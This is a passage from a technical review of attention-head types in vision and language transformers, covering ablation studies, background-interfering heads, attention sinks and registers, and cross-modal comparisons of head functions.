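In each trial, the researchers removed 96 heads by replacing each head's output with its mean over all training videos and token positions. This removes more information than averaging at each position separately, because it also deletes any part of the output that depends only on the token's position. They then averaged the model's final tokens into one vector per video and trained a new linear classifier on these vectors. They ran 3,000 trials per model for each of two tasks, so each head was missing in about 750 trials per task. The Action task has ten kinds of action,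 such as throwing and pouring, and the Object task has nine activities that involve instruments.

The researchers ranked the heads by importance on Action and removed the top or the bottom quarter. The middle columns show the change in Action accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows how many of the 96 most important heads for Action were also among the 96 most important for Object.

| Model | Top quarter removed | Bottom quarter removed | Shared by both tasks (chance: 24) |
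|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | +3.9 | 57 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | +12.9 | 51 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | +6.1 | 46 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | +8.6 | 34 |

Some heads therefore matter for both tasks, though the overlap in VideoMAE V2 is not far above chance. Removing the top quarter of heads also made all four models less accurate at telling whether an object moved left or right and whether an action succeeded.

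The gains from removing the bottom quarter are probably inflated. The Action test set has only 280 videos, and the researchers selected the heads by their effect on the same task. On the three tasks not used in the ranking, removing the same heads changed accuracy by between −5.2 and +8.9 points. Some heads may reduce accuracy, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the top quarter matters.

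The study also tested whether a head's measurable properties predict its importance. The researchers used ten properties, including attention distance in space and time, the size of the head's output, and its layer. They trained a model on some heads to predict the importance ranks of others. With seven properties, the rank correlation between predicted and actual importance was 0.28 in V-JEPA and 0.36 to 0.42 in the other models. Spatial attention distance was a useful predictor in all four, and heads with shorter distances tended to be more important. But even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variation in the ranks unexplained, so knowing that a head is local does little to predict how much the model needs it.

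The size of a head's effect on the tokens immediately after its attention block was an even poorer guide to its importance. When the researchers removed heads from V-JEPA, this effect had almost no correlation with the heads' importance rank (−0.05). After the small network that follows the block, the correlation was −0.21, where a negative sign means that larger changes go with more important heads.

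When they disabled that small network, some heads moved substantially up or down the ranking within their layer. They also kept only the less important half of the heads and retrained only the small networks, which restored some of the lost accuracy. A head's importance therefore depends partly on how later components use its output, which limits any classification based only on where a head attends or what it writes.

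### Removing local heads together

In V-JEPA, removing the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial attention distance lowered performance on Action by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 points for the quarter ranked most important. Sorting by distance was therefore better at finding the heads the model most needed, even though the importance ranking was built for this task. The two quarters overlapped only to a limited extent.

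The likely reason is that local heads can stand in for one another. A random trial removes only about a quarter of them, so the rest can compensate, whereas removing them all leaves few substitutes. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 also lost more Action accuracy without their most local quarter of heads than without their top quarter. In VideoMAE the two losses were about the same.

The study then tested what kind of attention the local heads need. For each removed head, the researchers averaged the attention weights over all videos and over all pairs of tokens with the same offset in space and time. This gave a fixed kernel, similar to Walmer's aligned attention maps but with a time dimension. They put the head back with these fixed weights, so it still copied content from the current video, but where it attended no longer depended on that video.

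| Quarter removed | Loss in points | Share restored by fixed kernels | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked most important | 34.3 | 27% | 25.0 |
| Most spatially local | 43.6 | 56% | 19.2 |

For the quarter with the shortest attention distance in time, the kernels restored 75% of the loss. So "attends to nearby tokens" describes more than half of what the local heads contribute to this task, and much less of what the individually important heads contribute. The remaining 44% of the local heads' loss could come from attention that depends on the video, or from variation in attention with the query's position, for example near the edges, which one kernel per head smooths over.

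In the study's perturbation experiment, which changed the central token by 2% of its length in 174 videos, chains of local heads also carried influence further than global heads did. With only the more local half of the heads, the effect even spread into other time slices. With only the more global half, responses were weaker overall. The global half may pass on less of any signal, so its weaker effect at the border of the image doesn't necessarily mean a shorter reach. Comparing each model's response at the border with its response next to the changed token would show whether the global half has a shorter reach or only weaker responses overall.

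These results come from video models, and image models don't need to track motion. The researchers also trained a new linear classifier after every removal, so the losses measure how much information a simple classifier can no longer read from the tokens, not how the model's own predictions would change.

Experiments on image models give some indirect evidence that short-range attention is important. *Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation* (2026) reports that blocking 75% of the connections between tokens made CLIP 2% worse at matching images with text and a classifier 7% worse. Keeping only local connections preserved performance 7.6 times better than keeping random ones. However, the experiments blocked connections rather than removing local heads, so they don't test the "local" label itself.

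### Expert, collaborative, interfering and redundant heads

If a head's importance depends on the other heads, it may make sense to classify heads by their relations. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, use four types, mainly in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14:

- Expert heads respond strongly to the regions that matter for a task, such as written letters or the outline of an object.
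- Collaborative heads attend to different parts of the same object. One group may cover a dog's ears and another its eyes.
- Interfering heads attend to background, such as trees or grass, that can mislead the classifier.
- Redundant heads attend to much the same regions as other heads.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025), a related method for language models, learns a soft switch for each head and classifies heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant by their effect on a task.

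Lu and colleagues tested the interfering heads of ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds. The random figure is the mean of five trials, with its standard deviation.

| Condition | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Random heads removed | 49.9% ± 2.5 | 76.2% ± 1.3 |
| Interfering heads removed | 60.1% | 83.3% |

The gain is about four standard deviations above the random mean, so the choice of heads clearly mattered. It is also close to the 12-point gain that Gandelsman and colleagues got in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 by choosing location heads from their descriptions. Other work on CLIP also supports removing selected heads. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) refines CLIP's image vectors by ablating heads, and Yeo, Mao and colleagues report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy with a method that removes misleading heads. Their method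 also strengthens features from useful heads, so the gain doesn't come from removal alone.

Whether a head is interfering depends on the task. Background information hurts accuracy on Waterbirds, but it helps a model name the country in a photograph, so a table of interfering heads would need a separate column for each task. A head can also be both useful and harmful. Madasu and colleagues found that the CLIP heads with the most consistent descriptions, whose removal usually hurts accuracy most, also learned correlations that amplify social biases.

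The evidence for the other three types is more visual. Lu and colleagues show that removing the redundant heads changes the attention maps little, while removing the same number of random heads noticeably distorts them. This suggests that the remaining heads cover the same regions, but heads that attend to the same patch can copy different information from it. For collaborative heads, the pictures show that the combined map of two groups covers more of the object than either group's map alone. Combining almost any two different maps would enlarge the covered area, so the pictures don't show that the model needs both groups. Testing that would require removing each group separately, then both together, and comparing the losses.

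Lu and colleagues also give a caption to every head in the last four layers of ViT-B/16. Some are specific. In the last layer, one head responds to numbers, another to letters and a third to mountainous regions. But 18 of the 48 captions describe vivid colours or strong contrast, and four contain the phrase "vibrant and contrasting colors". Three of those four captions belong to heads in the same layer.

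If these captions are accurate, more than a third of the late heads do nearly the same thing, and their captions don't distinguish them. But the captions may be a product of the captioning method. Most sets of striking photographs have vivid colours, so a captioner meant to identify a common theme may default to colour when it finds nothing more specific. Captioning random sets of photographs would show how often this happens. Removing the 18 heads together, and comparing the damage with that from removing 18 heads with varied captions, would show whether they have the same function.

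The captions for other models are often just as broad. One head of Swin-B "captures overall ambience of busy streets, forests, coasts and cafes", and one head of DeiT-B responds to "overall scene ambience". An ablation can't confirm or refute such a caption, because it is hard to say what a model should fail at without the head. Lu and colleagues describe the results for these two models as a sign that similar relations may exist in them. They support these results with pictures and captions, not with accuracy after removal.

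### Foreground and background heads by their effect on predictions

*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) scores heads by whether removing them makes the model rely less on the background. The method first finds the part of each image that the model needs by learning a mask. The mask is as small and smooth as possible while keeping the model's predicted probabilities close to the original when everything outside it is replaced by the image's mean colour. The 35% of pixels with the highest mask values become the foreground, and the rest become the background.

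The method then hides each region in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. With $q$ for the model's class probabilities on the whole image, the foreground information gain (FIG) and background information gain (BIG) are

$$\mathrm{FIG} = \mathrm{JS}(q,\, q_{-\mathrm{fg}}) \qquad \mathrm{BIG} = \mathrm{JS}(q,\, q_{-\mathrm{bg}})$$

where $q_{-\mathrm{fg}}$ and $q_{-\mathrm{bg}}$ are the probabilities with the foreground or the background hidden. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The background influence ratio (BIR) is the background's share of the total:

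$$\mathrm{BIR} = \frac{\mathrm{BIG}}{\mathrm{FIG}+\mathrm{BIG}}$$

The score of head $h$ is the average drop in BIG when the researchers set the head's weights to zero:

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \overline{\mathrm{BIG}} - \overline{\mathrm{BIG}}_{\text{without } h}$$

The bars mark averages over images. A high score means that hiding the background changes the prediction less after the head is removed. The method removes the 16 highest-scoring heads without retraining.

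In an invented example with two classes, hiding the foreground lowers the intact model's probability for the correct class from 90% to 50%, which gives a FIG of 0.102. Hiding the background lowers it from 90% to 70%, which gives the BIG in the table and a BIR of 0.24.

| Model | Correct class, whole image | Correct class, background hidden | BIG | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 70% | 0.032 | |
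| Without head A | 90% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Without head B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.032 |

Head A is the kind of head the method is meant to find. But removing head B makes the model give the same answer for every image, so B gets the higher score. A drop in BIG therefore doesn't show by itself that a head carried background information, and should be read together with FIG and accuracy after the removal.

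The mask defines foreground as the parts of the image the model uses, which may not match the object. If a model recognises camels by the desert around them, the mask may count the desert as foreground, and the heads that carry this misleading cue would not stand out. The mask's fixed share of 35% also cuts off parts of large objects and includes the surroundings of small ones.

*CIGMA* reports that removing the chosen heads from three vision–language models raised accuracy by 7.6 to 24.8 points and lowered the background ratio by 79.5% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The ranking of heads was stable across different random seeds and sets of scoring images, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between runs.

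The size of the gains is harder to accept because it doesn't fit other results from the same work. Of the 16 heads, Maliha and Hougen found four in layers 1–4, eight in layers 5–12 and four in later layers. Removing any one of these groups alone lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points and the background ratio by 0.015 to 0.035. The three reductions in the ratio add up to 0.068, but removing all 16 heads lowered it from roughly 0.4 to 0.07. Redundancy among the heads could explain part of this gap. It is much less clear why removing all three groups would greatly raise accuracy when removing any one of them slightly lowered it.

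The results for InternVL2-26B on Tiny-ImageNet raise the same doubt. According to Papernotes' summary of *CIGMA*, removing heads raised accuracy from 68.0% to 90.4% in the main comparison. In a separate test of how many heads to remove, accuracy was 79.6% with none removed, 82.1% with 16 removed and 80.2% with 32 removed. Maliha and Hougen ran this second test on a random 80% of the data, but that can't plausibly explain why the unmodified model was 12 points more accurate. Removing heads added 22.4 points in the main comparison and at most 2.5 in the second test, and the smaller gain is easier to believe.

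Maliha and Hougen also tested InternVL2-26B on two datasets built around misleading cues. Removing heads raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 86.2% on Waterbirds and from 62.4% to 84.7% on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. MDP, a method for making models smaller and faster, reached 71.1% and 64.6%. Their comparison didn't include removing 16 random heads. Random removal gained only about three points for Lu and colleagues and at most ten for Gandelsman and colleagues in ViT-L/14, so chance probably doesn't explain the 17-point gain on Waterbirds, though these smaller gains were measured in other models.

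### Which labels have causal support

The labels differ in how far removal or editing experiments support them.

| Label | Evidence from removing or editing heads | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Local heads, as a group | Removing them costs more than removing the individually most important heads, and fixed kernels restore over half of the loss | Good, in video models |
| Location heads in CLIP | Removal reduces reliance on backgrounds and hurts naming countries | Good |
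| Heads that respond to script in CLIP | Redirecting their attention stops misleading text from changing the prediction in many images | Good, though "letters" is too narrow a name |
| Interfering or background heads | Removal helps when the background misleads | Good for particular tasks, with doubts about the size of CIGMA's gains |
| Individual offset heads | Removing one changes its layer's output but hardly changes the prediction | Inconclusive, because another head may compensate |
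| Text-reading head on X-rays | Removal affects images with and without corner attention about equally | Only for what it attends to |
| Collaborative and redundant heads | Pictures of attention maps, some of them after removal | Weak |
| Object, figure and face heads | Overlap with outlines and agreement with human gaze | Descriptive |

The best-supported labels apply to groups of heads. Researchers removed several location heads or a quarter of all heads at once, so the results don't show that every head in a group is labeled correctly. Some heads could do nothing while the others cause the whole effect. Removing random subsets of the group would help identify the heads that do nothing, for the same reason that random joint ablation works on the whole model.

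Face heads would be a good next case because their label implies a clear prediction. Removing all of them from a DINO model should hurt recognition of people and animals more than recognition of buildings, and more than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers would. If removing them hurt both kinds of recognition equally, the heads would still attend to faces, but the model would be using their output for something more general.

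## Head types found in both vision and language models

Researchers had sorted the attention heads of language models into types before the vision transformer appeared in 2020. Several of those types resemble ones found in image models, such as heads that attend to a neighbouring token and heads that put most of their weight on a few uninformative tokens. But two heads with similar attention maps aren't necessarily the same type.

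### Catalogues of heads in language models

BERT is a language model trained to guess hidden words in a passage. As in a vision transformer, every token can attend to every other, and BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, like ViT-Base. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) recorded its attention on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Some heads attended to the previous or next word, some to punctuation or to the special tokens that mark where a passage begins and ends, and some to grammatically related words. In one head, direct objects attended most to their verbs 86.8% of the time, while always choosing the word two places to the left would have been right 40.0% of the time. No single head was good at grammar in general.

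*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) sets criteria for classifying the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. A head is positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. It is syntactic if it finds a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common relative position. One first-layer head pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a fairly uncommon one.

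They then trained the model further with a penalty on the number of active heads. With only ten of its 48 encoder heads, an English–Russian model stayed within 0.15 points of the full model's translation score of 29.6 on the 100-point BLEU scale. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. When very few heads were left, some positional heads also began to track grammar, so a head's type can change when other heads are removed.

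Later catalogues cover models such as GPT and LLaMA, which generate text one token at a time and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the published head types into four stages modelled on human problem solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the text, reasoning, and preparing the answer. Most of the known types belong to the middle two stages. Many were found by studying a single narrow task, such as choosing the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

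Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool at the AI company Anthropic for examining heads on a broad sample of text, and in *HeadVis* they applied it to the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had described one early head as measuring the width of a line of text. On broader text, the head also joins the two parts of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Another head was known for selecting multiple-choice answers, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever item the model is about to mention.

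Some language model researchers have concluded that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely reflects how it behaves on all kinds of text. Image researchers can be misled in the same way when they classify heads using only ImageNet photographs.

### What counts as a match

A vision head and a language head are the same type, in a strong sense, if they follow the same rule for choosing where to attend, they copy the same kind of information, and removing them has the same effect. Two heads can meet the first two conditions but not the third if the model uses the output of only one of them.

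Heads in separately trained vision and language models have to be compared using descriptions such as "copies the content of the token on the left", because the models' token vectors have no shared coordinates and so their matrices can't be compared directly. The damage from removing heads isn't directly comparable either, because the models do different tasks. A more useful test is whether removing these heads does more damage than removing other heads from the same model.

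### Previous-token heads and offset heads

Each token in a previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before it. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token, on average, and five that put more than half on the next one. Offset heads in vision transformers also attend to tokens at a fixed relative position, but on a two-dimensional grid.

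The 90% criterion could make this comparison more precise if it counted only the patches whose target exists. Without this correction, a perfect "left" head on a 14×14 grid would score only 92.9%, because the patches in the first column have no left neighbour. A perfect diagonal head would fail with 86.2%, because only 169 of the 196 patches have a target. Walmer and colleagues identified their offset heads by eye, so nobody knows how many would meet the criterion.

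A head can attend to the previous token for reasons other than its position. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, attends one token back when the two tokens form a year or a long word. Luger and colleagues found that it responds strongly only to the years from 1000 to 1986. The evidence that position determines attention is stronger for most offset heads in vision, because Li, Wang and colleagues found that these heads' attention patterns hardly change from picture to picture.

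Offset heads in vision models probably also copy the same kind of information as previous-token heads in language models. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the next one, and induction heads use it to continue repeated sequences. Vision researchers infer from attention maps that an offset head copies what the neighbouring patch shows, but they haven't decoded the head's output.

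The best evidence from language models on the effect of removing heads comes from *How Far Does BERT Look At*, by Guan, Leng and Li (2020). They used BERT-large, which has 384 heads, after training it to answer questions about a passage. For each head, they measured how much attention goes to the token itself, to special tokens and punctuation, and to tokens at various distances. A clustering algorithm used these measurements to sort the heads into four types. They then removed one type at a time, or replaced its attention with equal weights on all tokens, without retraining the model. The intact model's accuracy was 82.9%.

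| Type of head | Share of heads | Accuracy without these heads | Accuracy with equal attention instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 26% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Broad | 26% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Broad and special tokens | 34% | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Special tokens | 13% | 81.4% | 53.2% |

The model hardly worked without its local heads. Removing about as many broad heads lowered accuracy by only three points, so the number of removed heads can't explain the failure. The video transformer V-JEPA also lost a lot of accuracy without its most local heads.

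The two experiments support a match between local heads in vision and language models, but this group includes heads that attend to the query token itself or to a wider neighbourhood. The experiments don't isolate previous-token heads or offset heads. Guan and colleagues also set the removed weights to zero, which may exaggerate the damage. The evidence from individual heads is mixed. Positional heads were among the last to be pruned from the translation model, but removing one offset head from a vision transformer barely changed its predictions.

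### Sink heads in language models

The softmax makes a head's attention weights for each query token sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to copy. Suppose a ViT-B/16 head gives one token a score that is 8 higher than the scores of the other 196. That token gets $e^8/(e^8+196)$, or 94% of the weight. If the head's value and output matrices turn that token into a very short vector, the head adds almost nothing to the query token.

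Clark and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, where over half of the attention in layers 6–10 goes to separator tokens. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would give the separators about 1.6%. Separators also put more than 90% of their own attention on separators. This counts against one explanation the researchers considered, that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because separators doing that should attend broadly.

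*What Does BERT Look At?* proposes that attending to a separator token works as a "no-op", meaning that the head does nothing. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator. From layer 5 on, changing the attention weight on separators also hardly affects BERT's predictions.

The last row of the table above supports this explanation. Removing the heads that attend to special tokens lowered performance by 1.4 points, whereas forcing them to attend equally to all tokens lowered it by almost 30. Attending to a special token may therefore keep these heads from adding irrelevant information.

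In models that generate text, the usual sink is the first token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), it often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) attributes this to the models' one-directional attention, which lets every later token attend to the first one. A vision transformer has no position with this advantage. In text models, the first token also has nothing earlier to attend to, so attention never brings it information from other tokens (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025).

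The first token also tends to have an unusually long vector, almost ten times as long as those of other tokens in GPT-2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models without layer normalisation, a step that rescales token vectors. In these models, the first token's vector has an ordinary length, but heads may still attend to that token somewhat more than to others, so vector length is probably not the only cause of the extra attention.

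### High-norm patches and registers

In vision transformers, the sinks are usually patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots on plain background areas in DINOv2's attention maps. In the largest model, 2.37% of the patch tokens had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most others were below 100. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of training. They tended to come from patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours.

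Simple classifiers were trained on single tokens to find out what information the tokens contain. One classifier identified a token's position in the image, and others identified what the whole image showed.

| Token | Position | ImageNet class | Aircraft model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7% | 65.8% | 17.1% |
| High-norm patch | 22.8% | 69.0% | 79.1% |
| Class token | not tested | 86.0% | 87.3% |

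High-norm patches carry less information about their own location and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store global information.

They therefore added registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared in models trained with DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a supervised method. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, though the researchers used four. With registers in DINOv2, a method that finds objects without labels located them correctly in 55.4% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP, the figure fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

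High norm and high attention don't always occur together. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and found images in which a patch dominated the attention map of DINOv2-L without having a high norm, so identifying sinks only by their norm may miss some. They also found high-norm patches in small models, including DeiT3-S, so model size can't be the only cause.

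In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the high norms in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 appear after the MLP in layer 6, followed by strong attention from the class token. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at the high-norm patches. When the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the high norm and the class token's attention both moved to that patch.

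The same method can produce a register without retraining. Adding an empty token to the input and moving the activations there left zero-shot accuracy unchanged. In DINOv2, it raised object discovery on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. But setting the neurons to zero everywhere, so that no token had a high norm, lowered the zero-shot accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 by about 20%. The model evidently relies on a sink, which can lie outside the image.

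### How far the two kinds of sink match

Heads in vision and language models attend in much the same way. They put weight on a few tokens that contain little information about their own place in the input, and these tokens often have vectors with large norms.

The copied information may differ between language and vision models. If a generated text always starts with the same marker, the marker's vector is the same for every text because no other token can change it. A head that attends to it therefore always copies the same information. A high-norm patch contains information about the particular image, so a head could copy something useful from it. But the classifier results show only that the information is there, and a head's value and output matrices may discard it.

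He and colleagues provide some evidence that vision heads also use sinks to do nothing. They adopted a design from GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, which adds a learned number $b$ for each head to the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}} + e^{b}}$$

The weights on real tokens now add up to less than one, and the rest goes to an empty slot from which the head copies nothing. In the models with sliding windows, 94–97% of the heads moved more attention to this slot from the background than from objects. The heads therefore use a real no-op when the design provides one, which is hard to explain if they attend to background tokens only for their stored information.

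Removing the sink heads lowered BERT's performance by 1.4 points, while preventing sink tokens from forming lowered CLIP's by about 20%. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first experiment removes heads and leaves the tokens, and the second does the opposite. The remedies are more alike. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* notes that giving a language model a dedicated sink token during training can improve its performance, as registers do in vision.

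*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect in DINOv2-small. Removing the five most active features from the highest-norm patches changed the model's output by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers in a model that has them. This is weak evidence that high-norm patches don't matter, because Darcet and colleagues found no unusually high-norm patches in DINOv2 models of that size. Varma and colleagues took the top 2.37% of patches by norm, which selects some patches whether or not any are unusual. Removing the five least active register features changed the output almost as much (47.05%) as removing the five most active, so the register result gives little information about what the features encode.

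### The sparse repeating patterns

Sinks probably explain what Walmer and colleagues call sparse repeating patterns, the scattered patches that attract many late heads in their supervised and CLIP models. Several results favour this over Walmer's suggestion that the late layers compute the model's decision. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, high-norm patches appear around the middle of the network, where the object maps of the supervised and CLIP models also deteriorate. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patches in supervised and CLIP-style models of the Base size but not in DINO, whose maps stay clean. *SinkPruner* (2026), a method for discarding unneeded image tokens, reports that spikes in the class token's attention coincide with high-norm patches, often on the background. Sinks would also explain why Walmer and colleagues found that feature quality kept improving in the late layers, since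 attention to a sink need not change the other tokens' contents.

Nobody seems to have measured the norms in Walmer's own models, and the DINOv2-L result shows that attention can spike without a high norm. The best test would be to move the high norms, as Jiang and colleagues did, and check whether the whole repeating pattern moves with them in every head. If it does, many late "global" heads in these models may be sink heads.

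### Both kinds of sink in one model

Multimodal language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, so one system can contain both kinds of sink. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) measured the language model's attention during 1,000 questions about images. An ordinary image token received 0.15% of the attention, a high-norm token from the image encoder received 1.13%, and a sink that formed in the language model received 1.27%. By contrast, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model largely ignored the encoder's high-norm tokens. The two papers may have studied models that behave differently.

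The papers agree that sinks from the image encoder are distinct from those that arise inside the language model. Sinks that arise inside the language model have large values in the same few vector entries as the first text token, while sinks from the image encoder have large values in other entries. The two kinds therefore have similar effects on attention but different mechanisms.

### Heads that link similar tokens

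Duplicate-token heads in language models attend to earlier copies of the current token. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence in which John buys flowers for Mary. The name "John" occurs twice, a duplicate-token head detects the repetition, and later heads use that signal to suppress "John" as the answer.

The closest vision types are the early heads that group similar patches and the heads that match patches by colour. Both match patches by how similar they are, because two patches are almost never identical. The evidence is stronger for the colour heads, because position can't explain how they group patches.

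BERT has a head that is closer to the vision type. When two phrases refer to the same thing, this head links the later one to an earlier one 65% of the time, compared with 52% for picking the nearest phrase with the same main word. The gap is larger for ordinary nouns (58% against 40%), perhaps because the head can match synonyms. So heads in both modalities can match tokens that are similar but not identical.

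Duplicate-token heads in language models and grouping heads in vision transformers probably copy different information. A duplicate-token head signals that a word is a repeat. This signal is useless for most image patches, since a patch of sky, for example, is usually next to another patch of sky. A grouping head may instead average similar patches to get a cleaner description of a region. Researchers haven't tested this by decoding the heads' output, or by comparing the damage from removing grouping heads with the damage from removing other heads.

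### Heads that attend to the item that doesn't fit

A head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does the reverse of grouping. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random attention would do this about 20% of the time.

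They found the cause in the query–key match. A country's vector resembles those of its own cities (an average cosine of +0.17), but the head's query and key matrices reverse this, so the cosine between the country's query and its cities' keys is −0.47. For cities in other countries, it is close to zero. The head therefore picks out the foreign city by suppressing the country's own cities.

The heads in DINO that attend to faces also attend to the odd item in artificial displays. Their attention resembles that of the Claude head, but the rule behind it is unknown. In the DINO heads, the query is the class token, which doesn't belong to the group of similar items. The rare-word head in the translation model is also similar, but it attends to words that are rare in general, not to words that don't fit the sentence. A researcher could measure the same two cosines for patches in pictures with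 one odd object. A sign reversal like the one in the Claude head would be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

Even the language head is only partly understood. In ordinary text, some of its strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others have no odd item.

### Heads tied to a theme

Some heads produce output about a single theme, whichever tokens they attend to. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads, and in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which answers questions about images.

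A language model ends with a matrix that holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary. One method searches this matrix for the tokens whose vectors best explain a head's output over many inputs, using nearly the same algorithm as TextSpan. In Mistral-7B, one head's top tokens were the numbers 9, 1, 3, 7 and "five", and another's were nationalities such as "British" and "German". These themes resemble those of CLIP's number and location heads.

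To rank heads for a chosen concept, the method keeps only the tokens for that concept and calculates how much of each head's variation they explain. Basile and colleagues ranked Mistral's heads for country names and reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced accuracy on questions whose answer is a country, but accuracy on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads in the same layers had no significant effect.

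They did the same in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, using the heads' outputs at image patches. The table shows the accuracy after they reversed 16 heads, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

| Images used to choose the heads | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Traffic signs | Satellite photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28% | 43% | 53% | 90% |
| Satellite photos | 100% | 100% | 61% | 64% |

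The heads chosen for handwritten digits also matter for recognising house numbers, and 13 of the 16 heads are the same for both. This is good evidence for number heads that work across different kinds of picture. Basile and colleagues also think that intervening on these heads impairs traffic sign recognition because the signs contain numbers. That is less convincing, since intervening on the heads chosen for satellite photos impairs it almost as much. The model's ability to recognise signs may instead be easy to disrupt.

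Reversing 16 heads also removed almost all colour words from LLaVA's captions. For example, "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "a small dachshund wearing a sweater". The captions kept more than 80% of their quality by a standard measure. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five raised the number of colour words by more than 60%.

These heads belong to LLaVA's language model, not its image encoder, so the experiment shows that language heads keep their themes when the input is an image. The evidence for vision transformers comes from CLIP, which became worse at naming the country in a photograph when its location heads were removed. Similarly, Mistral became worse at answering with a country when the output of its country heads was reversed. The two experiments aren't equivalent, because reversing a head's output not only removes it but also pushes the model in the opposite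 direction.

The information that heads copy therefore matches well between vision and language models, though partly because both methods describe it in words and can find only themes that words can express. Neither method tests the rule that determines where a head attends. A location head in CLIP can attend to the Eiffel Tower and a nationality head in Mistral can attend to a surname, but their rules would have little in common.

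### Heads that point from words to image regions

In a multimodal language model, words and image patches are tokens in one sequence, so a head can connect a word to the part of the image it describes. Researchers call heads that do this reliably localization heads. The most similar type in a pure language model is BERT's coreference head, which connects phrases that refer to the same thing. A vision transformer has no word tokens, so it can't contain localization heads, although the class token's attention to an object looks similar on an attention map.

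Total attention to the image is a poor way to find localization heads, because a head can put a lot of weight on the image just by attending to a sink there. *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions work by Kang and colleagues that identifies sinks among the image tokens of multimodal models and analyses which heads concentrate on the image.

Jiang and colleagues show how large this distortion can be in a version of LLaVA. They averaged the attention from the answer to the image over all heads and layers, and the high-norm patches from the image encoder appeared as false bright spots in the resulting map. After they moved the high norms to an added register, the map matched the relevant regions better, and the model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The cleaner map helped explain why the model had picked the wrong person as the man closest to the camera. Because the map averages over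 all heads, it doesn't show which ones attend to the relevant regions.

### The pairs compared

| Language type | Vision type | Rule for attending | Information copied | Effect of removal | Evidence for a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token and next-token heads | Offset heads | Same, in one or two dimensions | Probably the same | Large in both, but only for local heads as a group | Good |
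| Sink heads (first token or separators) | Sink heads (mostly background patches) | Similar | May differ, because sink patches contain information about the image | No comparable experiments | Moderate |
| Heads for countries, numbers and other themes | CLIP heads for locations, numbers and other themes | Not compared | Similar themes | Similar for places | Moderate |
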